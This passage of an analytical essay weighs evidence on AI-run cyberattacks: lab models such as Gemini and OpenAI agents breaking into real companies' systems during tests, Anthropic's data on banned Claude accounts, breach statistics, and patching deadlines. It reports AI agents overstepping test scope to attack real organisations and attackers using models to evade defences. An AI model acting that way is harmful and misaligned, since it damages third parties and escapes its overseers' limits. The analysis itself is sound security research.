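Google's case became public on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had treated the three websites as within the scope of its test, and had stopped each time once it identified the target as a real company (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

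Google also said it had made sure the three companies knew. Irregular says it notified all the affected labs in late July, about two months after the break-ins, and the public learned of them nearly two months after that. Adkins's account of Gemini's restraint deserves some caution because Anthropic had made a similar claim about its research model before rerunning the test.

Models from three different companies attacked real organisations once they could reach them. These cases are better evidence about the models than about poor containment. Irregular says the same issue affected Google and the other labs, so the containment failures weren't independent.

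### From accidents to deliberate attacks

In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that "sophisticated cyber operations require continuous human direction". Its own case supports that advice, since agents found a target nobody had named, broke into a company that was monitoring its systems, and kept going for days without a person choosing their next steps. The Anthropic incidents show that a single agent can sometimes do this too, at least against weakly defended organisations.

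A criminal would have struggled to copy the OpenAI attack in July. The internal research model that carried out most of it was never on sale, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also used an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls that surround the public version of ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's incidents would cost less to reproduce, but a criminal would still have to get past the safeguards or use a capable open-weight model.

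The agents also had an easier job than most criminals in one respect, because they were looking for an answer to a test and didn't have to sell stolen data or collect a ransom. JadePuffer's agent destroyed a database but mishandled the extortion.

An OpenAI speaker predicted in August that attackers would deliberately use groups of agents like these "in the near future", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). This is plausible, particularly as open-weight models improve. But all these break-ins began in tests run by or for AI companies. They show that AI can enter real systems without step-by-step direction, but provide no evidence that criminals routinely use it that way.

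## Statistics on how common and how fast AI-run attacks are

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of cyberattacks that AI carries out. The most likely source is the annual breach study by Verizon, the American telecoms company, which collects cases from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, but its findings on AI include no count of breaches that AI carried out or assisted.

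The cases in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) are also fairly old, dating from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. That period includes the two campaigns Anthropic disclosed in 2025, but it ended before the Mexican breach, JadePuffer, the PaperCut campaign and nearly everything else that makes Check Point's claim plausible.

Newer cases might not help much, because Verizon sorts them by what the attacker did, using seven main categories such as hacking, malware and tricking people. If an AI agent broke into a company and chose every step itself, the case would go under hacking, along with break-ins by people. Verizon also says it often lacks specific details of an incident, and who or what chose each step is the kind of detail likely to be missing.

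Verizon reports that the median attacker used AI for help with 15 known techniques, and that some used it for 40 or 50. Anthropic gave Verizon these numbers from its own study of banned Claude accounts, so they don't describe the 22,000 breaches. Everyone in that study used AI, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of attackers do.

### The 31% that isn't about AI

Verizon's study found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, whether or not AI was involved. That figure has circulated mistakenly as the share of breaches that were AI-assisted, including in the May headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Some readers will have taken the headline as official because ThaiCERT is Thailand's computer emergency response team.

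The mistake is understandable because Verizon's press release for the study, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that 31% of all breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". "All breaches" is also slightly wrong, since the chart behind the figure leaves out staff mistakes and insiders' misuse of their access.

Other companies' counts have a similar problem. TechInformed reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. There is no total to compare this figure with, and an attacker can abuse a company's AI tool without letting an AI run the attack. Sysdig's count of more than 100 attackers who use models is more relevant, but it also lacks a total.

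### Anthropic's mapping of misuse

The most detailed statistics on how attackers use AI come from Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because they knew enough about each one's activity to match it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summary, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

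An observation is almost certainly one technique counted once for one account, rather than one attack, because accounts average 16.7 observations each and the median account used 16 different techniques. Someone who used Claude to break into fifty companies by the same method might therefore add no more to the total than someone who tried it once.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
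|---|---|
| Hiding from defences or disabling them | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people were therefore using Claude to prepare for attacks or to make their tools harder to detect. Only 54 accounts used it to move through a network, which is a large part of what an AI has to do to run a long intrusion. The data support Check Point's weaker claim, that AI plays some role at nearly every stage of an attack, much better than the claim that AI "now runs the operation".

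Guru and colleagues also report that moving between machines made up only 0.7% of observations. I would put less weight on that figure, because the catalogue lists far more ways of hiding than of moving between machines, so an attacker who does both will usually add more observations for hiding. The share of accounts avoids this problem, but we still can't tell from it why the number is low. Some attackers may have preferred to move between machines themselves, and others may never have got into a network.

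AI use shifted slightly towards work done after entry. From the first half of the year to the second, searches for the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this shift "subtle", and write elsewhere that the balance between early and late stages of an attack stayed stable over the year.

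Guru and colleagues also report that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Claude itself graded the attackers' skill. Guru and colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. The rise therefore doesn't show that AI-run attacks increased 1.7-fold.

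The study probably includes too many heavy users, because someone who spends weeks attacking companies through Claude leaves much more to analyse than someone who asks three questions. It also leaves out attackers who used another company's model or a private one. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts it banned for cyber misuse, so we can't tell how typical the 832 were.

### Why the catalogue has no entry for an AI in charge

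All 13,873 observations fitted existing entries in ATT&CK. The catalogue describes actions, so logging in to a second computer with a stolen password is the same technique whether a person or an agent decided to try it. AI-run attacks differ in how one action leads to the next, which a list of actions doesn't show.

The 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the work, received the maximum risk score of 100. The attackers used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. An analyst who had only the list of techniques would have had little reason to single out the campaign.

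In June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover attacks that an AI directs. Standard entries would let different companies count the same thing, which nobody can do now. But an AI provider, or a researcher with the attacker's logs, could apply the entries much more confidently than a victim could. The counts would still over-represent attacks carried out with models that somebody was monitoring.

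### Familiar weaknesses still dominate

THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) rounds up research released around August's Black Hat security conference. One finding was that identity or privilege played a part in 75% of completed investigations, which roughly means that the attacker misused somebody's account or its permissions. Phishing, stolen passwords, exposed services and badly configured systems all remained central to attacks.

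Cisco Talos found much the same in the cases it handled between April and June. More than half involved phishing and 65% involved abuse of login systems, according to *ID-based attacks rife as phishing, authentication abuse on the rise* (Gibson, 2026). *Nowhere, man* (2026), the annual study of attackers by the security company Sophos, concludes that the hype about AI "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense".

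Verizon found that 13% of breaches began with the abuse of credentials, but that figure covers only how intruders first got in, while Talos's 65% covers anything its investigators saw during the attack. An intruder who enters through a software flaw and then logs in elsewhere with a stolen password would count towards the 65% but not the 13%.

The studies are good evidence that attackers don't need new methods, but they offer little evidence of whether people or AI agents are using the old ones. The FortiGate attacker and JadePuffer's agent both relied on familiar weaknesses. Identity problems could still have turned up in three-quarters of the attacks in these studies even if AI agents had run them all.

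For most of the AI-assisted malware in Anthropic's data, Verizon found older programs that did the same job, with a median of 55 known examples. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. The usual protections should therefore still work against most AI-assisted malware, though defenders may have less time to use them.

### An invented year of break-ins

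The number of known AI-run attacks is a poor guide to the total. Suppose a country has 1,000 break-ins in a year and AI agents run 100 of them. In 60 of those, the operator is careless and either uses a monitored commercial model or leaves a server open. In the other 40, the operator is careful and runs a downloaded model on their own machines. If investigators recognise the AI in half of the careless cases but only one in twenty of the careful ones, they identify 32 of the 100 AI-run break-ins.

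| | Break-ins | Recognised as AI-run |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent, careless operator | 60 | 30 |
| AI agent, careful operator | 40 | 2 |
| No AI agent | 900 | 0 |

The country knows of 32 AI-run break-ins, or 3.2% of all break-ins, but the real share is 10%. Careless operators were behind 94% of the known cases but only 60% of all AI-run break-ins, so anyone who studied only the 32 would conclude that AI-run attacks are mostly clumsy work done with commercial models.

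The known cases could also mislead us about how much humans direct AI attacks. They will make attacks look more autonomous than they usually are if careful operators tend to approve every step while careless ones leave the agent alone, and less autonomous if careful operators have built systems that need no supervision.

Suppose the same 100 attacks happen the following year, but AI companies improve their monitoring and investigators recognise 45 of the careless cases. The known total rises from 32 to 47, an increase of almost half, although the attacks have not changed.

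Mistakes can also inflate the count. If investigators in the first year wrongly attribute 2% of the other 900 break-ins to an agent, perhaps because someone ran a script that a model had written, they add 18 false cases to the 32 real ones. More than a third of the 50 attacks recorded as "AI-run" would then be misclassified. Even a small error rate has this effect because break-ins without an agent are so much more common.

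I made up all the proportions, and nobody knows the real ones. But most of the real cases came to light through attackers' carelessness or an AI company's monitoring. For a better estimate, investigators would need to take a random sample of break-ins and check each one for signs of an agent. Even then, they often couldn't tell how much a person had directed the agent.

### How fast intruders spread

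Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. TechInformed reports that, according to CrowdStrike, criminals' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds. THE Journal's roundup also mentions breakout times below 30 minutes.

Neither figure is specific to attacks that used AI. CrowdStrike's average covers a year's break-ins by all kinds of attackers, with or without AI, though TechInformed presents the numbers under a heading about AI acceleration. The 27-second record is, if anything, a reason to suspect an ordinary script, because JadePuffer's agent needed 31 seconds just to respond to one failed login, while a finished program can try the next machine at once.

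Where AI's involvement is well established, attack times vary. The PaperCut attacker took over one school's network in seven minutes, and the password theft that Google described in September took less than six hours. These aren't breakout times, so they can't show whether an AI-run attack is usually faster than the average criminal's. An agent's main advantage may be that it can attack many victims at once and work through the night.

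### From a published flaw to an attack

Attackers also seem to be exploiting flaws sooner after they become public. Verizon says in its press release that attackers are using AI to cut the delay "from months to mere hours", but gives no measurement to support this. Verizon also acknowledges that the data predate the latest AI models.

A research agent called Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The flaw became public in February 2026, and Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days and five more groups within seven, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

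The researchers used AI in this case, but nothing shows that the attackers did. Six groups of people could have read the announcement and written the exploits themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google treats attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

The PaperCut campaign is much better evidence that AI shortens the delay, because the attacker used AI and broke into a real system within four hours of starting. Exploit_agent automated the same kind of work. But two cases are too few to estimate how much the typical delay has shrunk, or how much of the change is due to AI.

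### Google's count of exploited flaws

The best recent numbers come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from about 8 a month in 2025 to about 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August.

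The average of 11 exploited zero-days a month includes August, which had 22. The eight-month total was 88, so the first seven months had 66, or about 9.4 a month, which is only slightly more than the year before.

Attackers were not exploiting zero-days much more often than in 2023, when AI was far weaker. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The total for January to August 2026 is already close to that for all of 2025, but a quarter of it came in August.

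August's total is hard to explain by chance alone. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 9.4 a month, a month with 22 would occur about once in 3,000 months. August may be less unusual than that suggests, because one group may use several zero-days at once and one investigation may uncover them all. We would need a few more months of data to know whether August was the start of a sustained rise. Google hasn't linked its zero-days to AI, and one month's jump can't establish that link.

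Dividing Google's totals by the number of months shows where the growth was.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | About 8 | About 11 |
| Flaws already public | About 3 | About 7 |
| Rated high risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Rated lower | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that were already public, and denies that there was "a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). On these rounded figures, already-public flaws account for only a little over half of the growth, or about half using the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025.

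The last two rows are more striking, because flaws that Google rates high risk account for the whole increase. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Greig that attackers can usually exploit such a flaw reliably and on a wide scale, with no major obstacle. One would expect an automated system to do best with these flaws, but a sensible human attacker would choose them too.

### Whether AI caused the rise

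Google Threat Intelligence Group opens its report by claiming that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. Later, in a passage Greig quotes, the researchers write only that "it is possible" that attackers find AI useful for turning published flaws into working attacks. The second statement is closer to what the numbers support, because Google measured exploitation but not how much of it involved AI.

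AI is more strongly linked to the discovery of flaws. The number of flaws published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Unit 42's automated system alone confirmed 14,090 in two months. More published flaws could lead to more attacks even if no attacker used AI, because attackers can try each one on systems whose owners are slow to install the fix.

Half of the flaws that Google believes AI found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI at important systems. Markovic reports that Google rated 39% of AI-found flaws as low risk and 58% as medium, compared with 69% low and 28% medium for the rest, which leaves about 3% above medium in each group. The severity of AI-found flaws therefore can't explain the jump in high-risk attacks, though there may be more flaws of every kind.

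Nobody can count AI-found flaws accurately because public records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own flaws without publishing a record. Google saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of all flaws published in 2026.

### Shorter deadlines for fixing flaws

Because attacks are faster, governments are asking for flaws to be fixed sooner. The United States has set a three-day deadline for the highest-risk flaws, and India has advised acting within 12 hours.

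Most organisations are far from meeting either the American or the Indian deadline for fixing flaws. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, lists as known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, which is 14 times the American deadline and 86 times the Indian one.

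The PaperCut campaign is good evidence for the three-day deadline. The attacker began work on the flaws four days after the fixes came out, so a school that installed the fixes within three days would have been protected against attacks on those flaws. BeyondTrust customers who met the deadline would also have been protected if attacks didn't start much before the fourth day.

The argument for 12 hours is that three days may soon be too long. Exploit_agent starts work as soon as a fix appears. If it can produce a working exploit in the four hours that the PaperCut attacker needed, even an organisation that follows India's advice could apply the fix too late.

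However, organisations have to meet a short deadline with the staff they already have, and in Verizon's data the median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier. Updates also sometimes break the systems they are meant to protect, so a hospital has good reason to test one before installing it everywhere. Only one flaw in 431 is known to be exploited, so rushing to fix everything would mostly waste effort. That is a reason to limit short deadlines to the highest-risk flaws, as the American one does.

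Patching quickly can also make it harder to find an intruder who is already inside. When Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler products in September, Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant advised customers to check for a break-in before installing the fix. "Patching alone may not eradicate the threat actor," he wrote, as Mascellino reports. A thorough check could easily take more than 12 hours.

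A deadline for installing fixes doesn't protect against stolen passwords, and Cisco Talos found this kind of problem in most of its investigations. The FortiGate attacker would have got into the same 600 devices even if they had all been fully up to date.

Requiring fixes within three days seems reasonable for a short list of flaws that attackers can exploit easily and at scale. A twelve-hour deadline is realistic mainly where updates install automatically or the owner can disconnect the vulnerable system until someone has tested the fix.
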